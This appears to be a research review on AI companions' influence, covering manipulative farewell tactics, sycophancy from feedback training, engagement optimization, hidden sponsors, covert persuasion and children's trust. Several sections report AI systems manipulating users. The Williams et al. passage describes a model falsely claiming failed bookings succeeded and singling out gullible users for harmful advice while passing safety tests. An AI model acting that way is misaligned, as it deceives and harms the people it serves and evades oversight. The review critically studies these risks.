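A month with a friendly chatbot made participants slightly more likely to believe that AI can really feel. That belief might make guilt more effective, and companion apps have an opportunity to use guilt when someone says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of records, and more often in longer conversations.

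The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two people classified the replies to the goodbye. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps used at least one manipulative tactic: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so companion apps do not have to use these tactics. Every conversation was short and began afresh, which suggests that the other apps send these messages by default, not only to devoted users.

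To measure the effect of manipulative replies to a goodbye, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed |
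|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
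| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, raising the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.6. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to fourteenfold, but the multiple is large partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. People stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

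Users spent much of that time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the users repeated that they were going. About 43% answered politely, including one who replied "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" when the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm. People did not report staying because they enjoyed the conversation more. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people wrote back to the other messages. Guilt explained none of the effects.

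Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the parting message "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A chatbot's parting words can evidently delay someone who has no close relationship with it. The experiment is weak evidence about a user like Marta, because fifteen minutes is too short to form much of a relationship and the message relies on curiosity, which doesn't require affection. De Freitas predicts that guilt will work better on people who are more attached, but this prediction is untested.

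Companies might avoid these tactics if users punished them for it. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells from an imaginary app and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. The last two also made people more willing to criticise the app publicly and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. But "one more thing" provoked no more backlash than the neutral farewell, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative. Market pressure may therefore lead companies to drop emotional neglect and restraint but keep "one more thing", the most effective of the messages.

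Participants in these experiments could stop talking to Jessie without regret. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had more at stake, having been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care, begged for love and started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

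A companion's suicide threat puts far more pressure on a user than a promise of "one more thing", particularly if the user half believes that the companion can die. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and public posts about AI relationships, so their study cannot show how common such messages are. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that chatbots express no jealousy or distress when users leave.

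### Other reasons people keep coming back

An app's design can keep people using it regardless of what the companion writes. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) evaluated Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script in each app at sign-up, before paying and after subscribing, then returned after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. Two other researchers independently marked any "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense.

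All five apps had many dark patterns that encouraged spending or longer use. Among them, the team counted 87 that involved misleading, hidden or delayed information. Linky offers daily tasks and slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggests similar characters whenever a user closes a chat. Replika keeps a "diary" for the companion, which makes the companion seem active while the app is closed.

Rauh and colleagues also searched nearly 14,000 app-store reviews for reports of the same features, but reviews cannot show how much a feature changes what users do. The findings are still a reason to be careful about using time spent as a measure of attachment. A person who opens Linky every day may be fond of a character or want to finish the daily tasks.

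People may also come to a chatbot ready to bond. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 adults who used Replika or Character.ai, then invited some of them to talk once a week for a month with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The researchers told the chatbot little more than that it was a companion and should listen and keep its replies short. From the third week, participants' ratings of this chatbot began to converge with their ratings of their own companion.

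In both parts of the study, people who believed that a chatbot could think and plan tended to feel more of a parasocial bond with it. Those who felt such a bond engaged more with it, and those who engaged more were more attached and dependent. The researchers present this as a sequence, but the evidence is correlational, and someone already dependent on a chatbot may talk to it more and come to see it as more capable. The convergence is also hard to interpret, because only 84 of the 110 people who began the month completed it, and those who cared least about the chatbot may have dropped out.

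### People who stop

Many people who did not choose to use a companion app seem to find it easy to give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked 65 people from each group whether they had kept up the activity. Of the chatbot users, 14 (22%) had, compared with 40 (62%) of the word-game players. By then, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing word games.

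The chatbot also had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Lonelier people were no more likely to see Replika as human-like, contrary to what one might expect from the theory that a wish for company encourages anthropomorphism. People who said they wanted someone to talk to were more likely to see it that way, which suggests that the desire for contact matters more than loneliness. Participants with signs of psychological vulnerability did not report greater effects on their social lives than others, though only 31 of them were in the chatbot group.

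Other studies summarised by Guingrich and Graziano also had mixed results. In a five-week study of 149 people, those encouraged to use chatbots socially became more attached but not more dependent. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, those who used it longer were lonelier and more dependent, but these associations were small and could mean that lonely people use it more.

The word-game result is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook nearly everyone who tries them. It does not show that they are harmless to people who seek them out, since the researchers chose the activity and told participants not to share sensitive information with Replika. A few people can also become strongly attached without this showing in the average. Habit is also different from influence, since someone may play Wordle every morning for years without getting any advice from it about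 their family.

### Do attached users comply more?

Nearly all of this research measures how people feel about a chatbot or how long they use it. Few studies test whether attached users are more likely to follow its advice or agree to its requests. The farewell experiments tested a request, but the participants had used the chatbot for at most 15 minutes. The relationship-seeking trial lasted long enough for attachment to grow, but its published results on reliance come from questionnaires.

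*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) counts against the idea that regular contact alone gives a chatbot great hidden influence. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The study does not test attachment directly, because the platform was not a companion app and the chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening.

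Influence can also occur without a stronger bond. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and other scenarios with a neutral chatbot. Their judgements shifted only after they talked to the persuasive chatbot, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Yet participants found the two chatbots equally likeable. The study was small, but it shows why a change of mind after a friendly conversation does not prove that the friendliness caused it.

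A bond probably matters more for some requests than for others. Guilt and fear of loss give Marta direct reasons to stay online or keep paying for Leo. They give her less reason to change her medication, unless she thinks refusing would damage the relationship or has come to trust Leo's judgement. Evidence that companions can delay a goodbye is therefore not enough to show that their medical or financial advice has similar influence.

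Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could help fill this gap. Each week, participants in their trials also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers had assigned the friendly and cold versions at random, so the answers could show whether a chatbot that fosters attachment also gets people to change their minds or give more money. They plan to publish those results separately.

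## Why a chatbot may push against its user's interests

If Marta comes to trust Leo's judgement, that trust could lead her to visit her sister or to stay at home, depending on what Leo recommends. The fourth premise of the argument is that a chatbot can push users against their own interests. This can happen even when the program isn't malicious. A developer may train the model on a poor measure of what is good for people, an operator may earn more from some replies than from others, or a sponsor may pay for a recommendation.

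### How training on approval produces flattery

Consider again the woman with high blood pressure who tells a chatbot that her tablets are slowly poisoning her. Training on ratings can make a sycophantic answer more likely in four steps:

1. The model produces various replies to messages like hers. Some agree with the user, while others explain that the tablets help prevent strokes.
2. Users or paid raters mark the replies they like. People enjoy hearing that they are right, so agreement tends to get slightly better ratings.
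3. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives agreement a higher score.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, then repeats the process with the new version.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. In a common form of this training, the ideal result for a choice between agreeing and correcting is:

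new odds of agreeing = old odds × (share of raters preferring agreement ÷ share preferring correction)^(1/β)

The number β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model used to agree 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) and 60% of raters prefer agreement. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so the model would then agree about 87% of the time. Developers also reward accuracy and other qualities, so the calculation illustrates a tendency, not the behaviour of any particular product.

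Users also rate advice before they can see its consequences. The woman may click the thumbs-up tonight and have a stroke two years later.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become noticeably sycophantic (Tamai and Dan, 2026, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*). OpenAI soon explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update combined several changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause, but the episode suggests that the mechanism operates in commercial products as well as in theory.

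### A model that singled out susceptible users

A few months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could do in the worst case. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from simulated users played by other language models. The table shows what the simulated users were set up to reward and what the chatbot learned.

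| Conversation | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
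| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In these tests, every user rewarded the harmful replies. To make the therapy conversations more realistic, the researchers then made only some users susceptible and described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this using other clues when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

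Ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and discouraged people from travelling instead.

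Because the researchers decided what pleased the users, the experiment shows what a model may learn if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. The result matters for children and patients because a chatbot could treat most users well, and score well on average, while harming a small group it can easily recognise.

Later tests show that sycophancy varies greatly between models. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated conversations with deluded users, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. Developers can evidently reduce the problem a great deal, at least in its more obvious forms.

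### Warmth and accuracy

A developer might also make a chatbot sycophantic by trying to make it kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions with checkable answers.

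The warm models had higher error rates than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. They did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them worse overall. When the researchers trained two models on cold, concise replies instead, accuracy fell little or not at all, which suggests that warmth caused the additional errors.

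The difference in error rate between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It was 6.8 points for a plain question, 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. A frightened patient who has already reached the wrong conclusion may therefore be especially likely to get a bad answer from a warm chatbot.

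The study used test questions with an added sentence about the user, not conversations with patients. The researchers also trained only for warmth, while a company can train for warmth and accuracy together. The later journal version has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Instructing a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, so an operator could cause some of this harm without retraining the model.

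### What flattery does to judgement

Sycophancy would matter less if users recognised it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

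After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis in the study's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, which is a likely reason for the change in judgement.

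Being less willing to apologise is not always a mistake, since someone who was in the right may have no reason to. But sycophantic replies make people more confident that they were right, whether or not they were. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

Users rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly, so if a developer trains on those ratings, replies that distort people's judgement will become more common. The effect does not seem to be confined to vulnerable people. The preprint concludes that "anyone" can be susceptible, which supports the fourth premise but counts against treating susceptibility to flattery as a special weakness of children and patients.

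### Engagement as a business goal

An operator may care more about whether users keep talking than about how they rate a reply, and these goals can conflict. A vague, sympathetic reply to Ines's question about her doctor might keep her up for another hour, when a good answer might have ended the conversation in a minute.

The companion app Chai provides unusually direct evidence because its developers published their method in 2023. Williams and colleagues cite the paper as an example of commercial interest in engagement. Chai's developers trained a reward model on signs of engagement in past conversations and used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, conversations became up to 70% longer. The developers present this as a success, but their measure doesn't distinguish users who are enjoying a story from users who cannot stop.

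Companion apps' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes are consistent with the same incentive, although an audit of the replies cannot show why a company's chatbot sends them. Lawsuits also allege that chatbot companies designed their products to foster dependence, but a complaint proves little about a company's motives unless it quotes the company's own records.

An operator's incentives also depend on how its chatbot is funded. Advertising and payments for extra messages reward long conversations. A flat monthly subscription gives the operator a reason to keep users subscribed, but each extra message adds to its computing costs. A hospital that pays for its own chatbot may want patients to finish quickly, so the chatbot could cut short a conversation that a worried patient needs.

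People also return to products that are useful, so training for engagement will sometimes make a chatbot better. The danger is greatest when users cannot easily tell whether their time was well spent, or will only find out much later.

### Hidden sponsors and the "fake friend"

A third party may also pay to influence the conversation. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a situation in which people trust a chatbot that appears to support them while it serves goals that conflict with their own. The resulting harms include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

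Erickson's case against advertising rests on people's tendency to become more sceptical when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. A banner beneath an answer triggers this scepticism, but a paid recommendation inside the answer may not. Earlier research suggests that users often miss such recommendations unless they are labelled. People may also trust a chatbot's health information more than a search engine's.

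In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025), Erickson illustrated the danger by prompting ChatGPT to hide advertisements in its answers to an imaginary user with symptoms of depression. One answer suggested a "refreshing Pepsi", another the antidepressant Lexapro, and a third Grey Goose vodka. ChatGPT was not advertising these products, so the examples show only that such answers are easy to produce.

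The vodka is the most shocking example, but the antidepressant is harder to deal with because it might be a reasonable suggestion for someone with depression. The patient couldn't tell whether the chatbot suggested it for medical reasons or because the manufacturer had paid, and checking the answer's accuracy might reveal nothing wrong. Memory creates a similar difficulty. If a chatbot recommends Pepsi to someone who has often mentioned liking it, even the operator may struggle to tell an advertisement from a personal suggestion.

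A sponsor could influence a chatbot without having it name a product. *Advertising Is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, warns that a chatbot might emphasise certain topics or use language with particular associations. For instance, a chatbot that often mentioned how tiring it is to cook could help sell ready meals.

ChatGPT has since started to show advertisements. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a trial for some American users and promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. It also promised not to show them next to conversations about health or to users it believed to be under 18. Anthropic announced soon afterwards that Claude would carry no advertising. OpenAI's rules address Erickson's main worry, but outsiders cannot easily verify that money has no effect on the answers,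 and a company can change its policy.

### Do hidden aims change people's minds?

A chatbot with a bad aim can do harm partly because it can persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some chatbots argued against the theory and others argued for it, with permission to lie. Both kinds changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants trusted AI more after talking to one that promoted the conspiracy.

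Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the chatbot's influence. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These defences work less well against a sponsor who has no need to lie, because a chatbot can recommend an expensive treatment using only true statements.

Everyday advice is closer to the situation Erickson describes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 British and American adults ask GPT-4o about subjects such as investing, loneliness or mental health apps. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either beneficial or harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on AI. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

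Participants' ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction. This average doesn't measure successful manipulation, because it includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. The researchers also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's ratings moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). An operator that scans conversations for manipulative language could therefore miss the ones that changed people's minds the most.

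Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden harmful objectives moved people towards worse options in financial and emotional decisions. Giving the chatbots explicit psychological tactics added little, which suggests that a hidden aim may be enough for a capable model to find its own way of steering someone.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

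In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure the relevant subject came up. It may not come up in ordinary use, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their study of American registered voters, one group used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks to become familiar with it before the covert arguments about universal basic income began. Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

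The researchers calculated how covert argument and open conversation would each change a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A single open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, covert argument had a tiny but probably real effect.

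One reason for the difference is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never saw a mention. The numbers were this low even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform after five weeks to create more opportunities.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who encountered its argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives a rough estimate for those who did encounter it:

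0.034 standard deviations ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation (0.36). People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but it did not persuade them more. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up. A likely reason is that each mention was brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

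Even with this restrained approach, people with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it. Their actual use did not fall detectably during the experiment, though they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

### Slow influence on a dependent user

The experiment is good evidence that an operator cannot easily change millions of political opinions by adding a secret instruction. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that there is no evidence outside studies of the persuasive power that chatbots show in them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve. Both are mainly concerned with public persuasion, however, and there may be no public sign if a chatbot leads one patient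 to skip a medicine.

Basic income rarely came up in the voters' conversations, but Marta may mention her sister every evening. Leo would therefore have far more openings, and could spend a whole conversation on her sister without seeming to change the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that hidden persuasion can work better when the user is already talking about the subject.

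Marta's attachment might also make her less suspicious, or less willing to leave if she became suspicious. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A capable operator could also train the model to persuade, as well as adding an instruction. Dalmiere and colleagues found that training a model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive. Further training on pairs of arguments, to make the model favour the one in each pair that had shifted people's ratings more, brought no clear benefit.

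None of this shows that slow influence on dependent users is strong. The voters did not become easier to persuade when there were more opportunities to persuade them, and someone who talks to Leo every night has many chances to notice that it always finds fault with her sister. The experiment weakens the assumption that small hidden pushes add up over time.

It also tested only arguments against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot reinforces those beliefs. If Marta is already angry with her sister, Leo can encourage her to stay away by agreeing with her, and she has little reason to resist or be suspicious when she hears that she is right.

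## Children and adolescents

Marta has had decades to learn that someone who always takes her side may not be giving her good advice, while a ten-year-old has had much less practice. This is one reason to accept the argument's fifth premise, that children and patients are less able than other people to resist a chatbot's influence. However, few studies have tested children and adults in similar circumstances.

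### What changes with age

Children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of AI toys by the American non-profit organisation Common Sense Media.

Preschoolers are selective about whom they believe. In a classic experiment, a child hears two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then disagree about something new. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* explains that preschoolers tend to believe the person who was right before. From about age four, they also favour people who are older, more familiar or nicer. A talking toy can seem familiar and nice whether or not it is accurate.

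A speaker's confidence can mislead children. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds and found that they preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before, the older children were more likely than the younger ones to side with a hesitant speaker who had been right. Weighing past accuracy against confidence is harder with a chatbot, which often sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

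Older children can be easier to influence than younger ones in some ways. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, had 41 five- and six-year-olds rate the attractiveness of faces and then showed them a group's ratings. Half an hour later, the six-year-olds' ratings had moved towards the group's, but the younger children's had not.

Research on television advertising suggests that many children can tell an advertisement from a programme by about five, but that until seven or eight most do not understand that it is meant to sell them something. If a chatbot toy mentions a paid feature in the middle of a chat, without the beginning and end that mark a television advertisement, even a ten-year-old might take it for a friendly suggestion.

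*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that older children are less impressed by human-like features but more inclined to trust the information a machine provides. It also cites a finding that school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and increasingly so with age, which counts against the fifth premise.

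Teenagers can often reason about as well as adults when they are calm. But their self-control is still developing, and it is weaker when they are excited or upset. They also care a great deal about what their peers think. A fifteen-year-old may understand why a companion chatbot promises "one more thing" at bedtime and still stay up to hear it.

### Trusting a machine's knowledge and trusting its friendship

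Studies of children's "trust" in chatbots often leave it unclear whether the word refers to confidence in a chatbot's answers or emotional attachment to it. A child can rely on a chatbot for the capital of Peru without wanting to tell it a secret, or adore a toy without thinking it knows much.

In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), researchers showed children pictures of robots and described one as having a mind, one a heart and one a body. Some children decided which robot to believe when two of them disagreed about a fact. Others decided which robot's example to follow when sharing out cookies. In earlier experiments in the same project, children had rated robots with any of these capacities as both better sources of information and better social partners than a comparison robot. Telling a child that a toy has feelings may therefore also make the child more likely to believe its factual claims.

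Children's trust in machines does not simply decline with age. In *Shall I Trust You?*, children aged three, five, seven and nine played a trust game with either a person or a robot. The three-year-olds were the most trusting overall, though at first they trusted the person more readily than the robot. The seven-year-olds trusted the robot more than the person.

### When a robot is wrong

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest comparison of children with adults. The researchers adapted a 1951 experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as another. Actors posing as participants answered first and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, the real participants went along with them about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

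Vollmer and colleagues had 60 adults do this test alone, with three human actors or with three small humanoid robots. The human actors made the adults less accurate, but the robots did not. They then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. In the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with robots made more mistakes than those tested alone, and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. The children with robots did no worse in the six rounds where the robots were right, so the robots had not merely distracted them.

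The children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into their school. The study did not test children with human actors, so we do not know whether classmates would have swayed them more. The adults may have resisted only because they did not see small robots as their equals. A private conversation with one chatbot lacks the pressure of a unanimous group.

Children do not always follow robots. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 pupils aged 9 to 14 played a miming game in groups of four, led by a robot that performed some actions oddly. To mime flying, for instance, it tilted its outstretched arms like a gliding plane instead of flapping them. The pupils tended to ignore the odd versions and copy each other. They had been learning to program the robot, which may have made it less impressive to them. The evidence on adults is also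 mixed. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites research in which adults did conform to robots.

In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked through a geometry problem with a robot that argued with them, much as a chatbot can. After all of them had found evidence for the right solution, the robot proposed a wrong one. Three students accepted it at once, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out. The robot used plausible arguments, without deliberate flattery or appeals to authority, so its success is better evidence of the students' grasp of geometry than of their susceptibility to emotional pressure. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a classmate or a textbook with the same error would have misled as many.

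*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, published before the first experiment. They tested 40 students, with an average age of 17.7, on eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits. The robot argued for the right answer six times and the wrong answer twice. Based on estimates of the students' ability, it moved 75% of them away from the results they would have achieved alone. They did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Students with more experience of language models were more likely to follow it, including on the two easy questions where it was wrong.

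Students agreed with the robot in 94.4% of cases when it sounded certain and 71.4% when it sounded unsure. But the researchers varied its certainty only on questions where it was right, so these figures do not measure how many students would accept a wrong answer from a confident robot.

Neither school experiment included a group of older adults. The experiments with chatbots that promote conspiracy theories found that adults also accept well-argued falsehoods. The school results therefore show that a machine can change students' answers, but not that students are easier to mislead than their parents.

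### Whom children would ask

When children can choose whom to ask, they seem to have sensible ideas about who knows most. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Almost all (98%) chose a doctor over a chatbot, and 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. Their reasons included each source's credibility, their beliefs about technology and how comfortable they felt with a person. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but cannot experience things or empathise.

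This is a short account of a student research project, which posed a hypothetical choice between sources that were all equally easy to consult. Ines might well say she trusts her doctor more than a chatbot, but she can still use the chatbot on Sunday night, when her doctor is unavailable. A chatbot also lets her avoid an awkward conversation. The 40% who preferred a chatbot to a grown-up matter more for everyday use than the 2% who preferred it to a doctor, because the alternative at home is usually a parent.

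Ozturk and colleagues let 115 pupils aged about 8 to 18 build chatbots in three educational programmes. The pupils made 119 chatbots and adjusted how confident, transparent, formal and assertive they were, each on a scale from 1 to 3. A highly transparent chatbot explained its limits and sources without being asked.

| Pupils | Average confidence setting | Average transparency setting |
|---|---|---|
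| Elementary school (about 8 to 9) | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school (10 to 13) | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school (14 to 18) | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger pupils may have thought that a trustworthy chatbot should sound confident, while older ones wanted it to admit what it did not know. But the three groups attended different programmes, and only 15 pupils were in high school, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

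Some of the younger pupils seemed to use "trustworthy" to mean that a chatbot did what it was designed to do. Ten of the middle schoolers' 34 hobby chatbots gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One pupil had made two chatbots, one of them designed to be wrong, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". By that standard, a chatbot designed to sell things could also be trustworthy. Asking a twelve-year-old whether a chatbot is trustworthy may therefore reveal little about whether the child believes what it says.

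Another middle schooler set confidence to the highest level for a chatbot designed to be wrong, but to medium for a study assistant so that it would accept correction. This pupil understood that a chatbot can sound certain and still be wrong. Building chatbots may be a good way to teach this, though the study did not test whether pupils resisted bad advice afterwards.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

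Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on how adolescents react to a chatbot's manner in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and had them read two conversations in random order. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

In the "relational" version, the chatbot talks like a friend. It says being ignored "must've really hurt", and when the pupil says nobody cares, it replies, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." It encourages the pupil to tell the group how they feel and ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens."

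The "transparent" version is polite but more detached. The chatbot says, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." It adds that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally and that explaining one's feelings clearly can improve teamwork. In this version too, the pupil decides to speak to the group the next day. The two conversations are almost the same length.

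The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The adolescents clearly felt closer to the relational chatbot, and this difference was the largest and most reliable. The chatbot's effects on trust and helpfulness are less certain. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both versions similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant in their main analysis. The trust rating also came from a single question about whether the adolescents could trust the chatbot, which might refer to its advice or its friendship.

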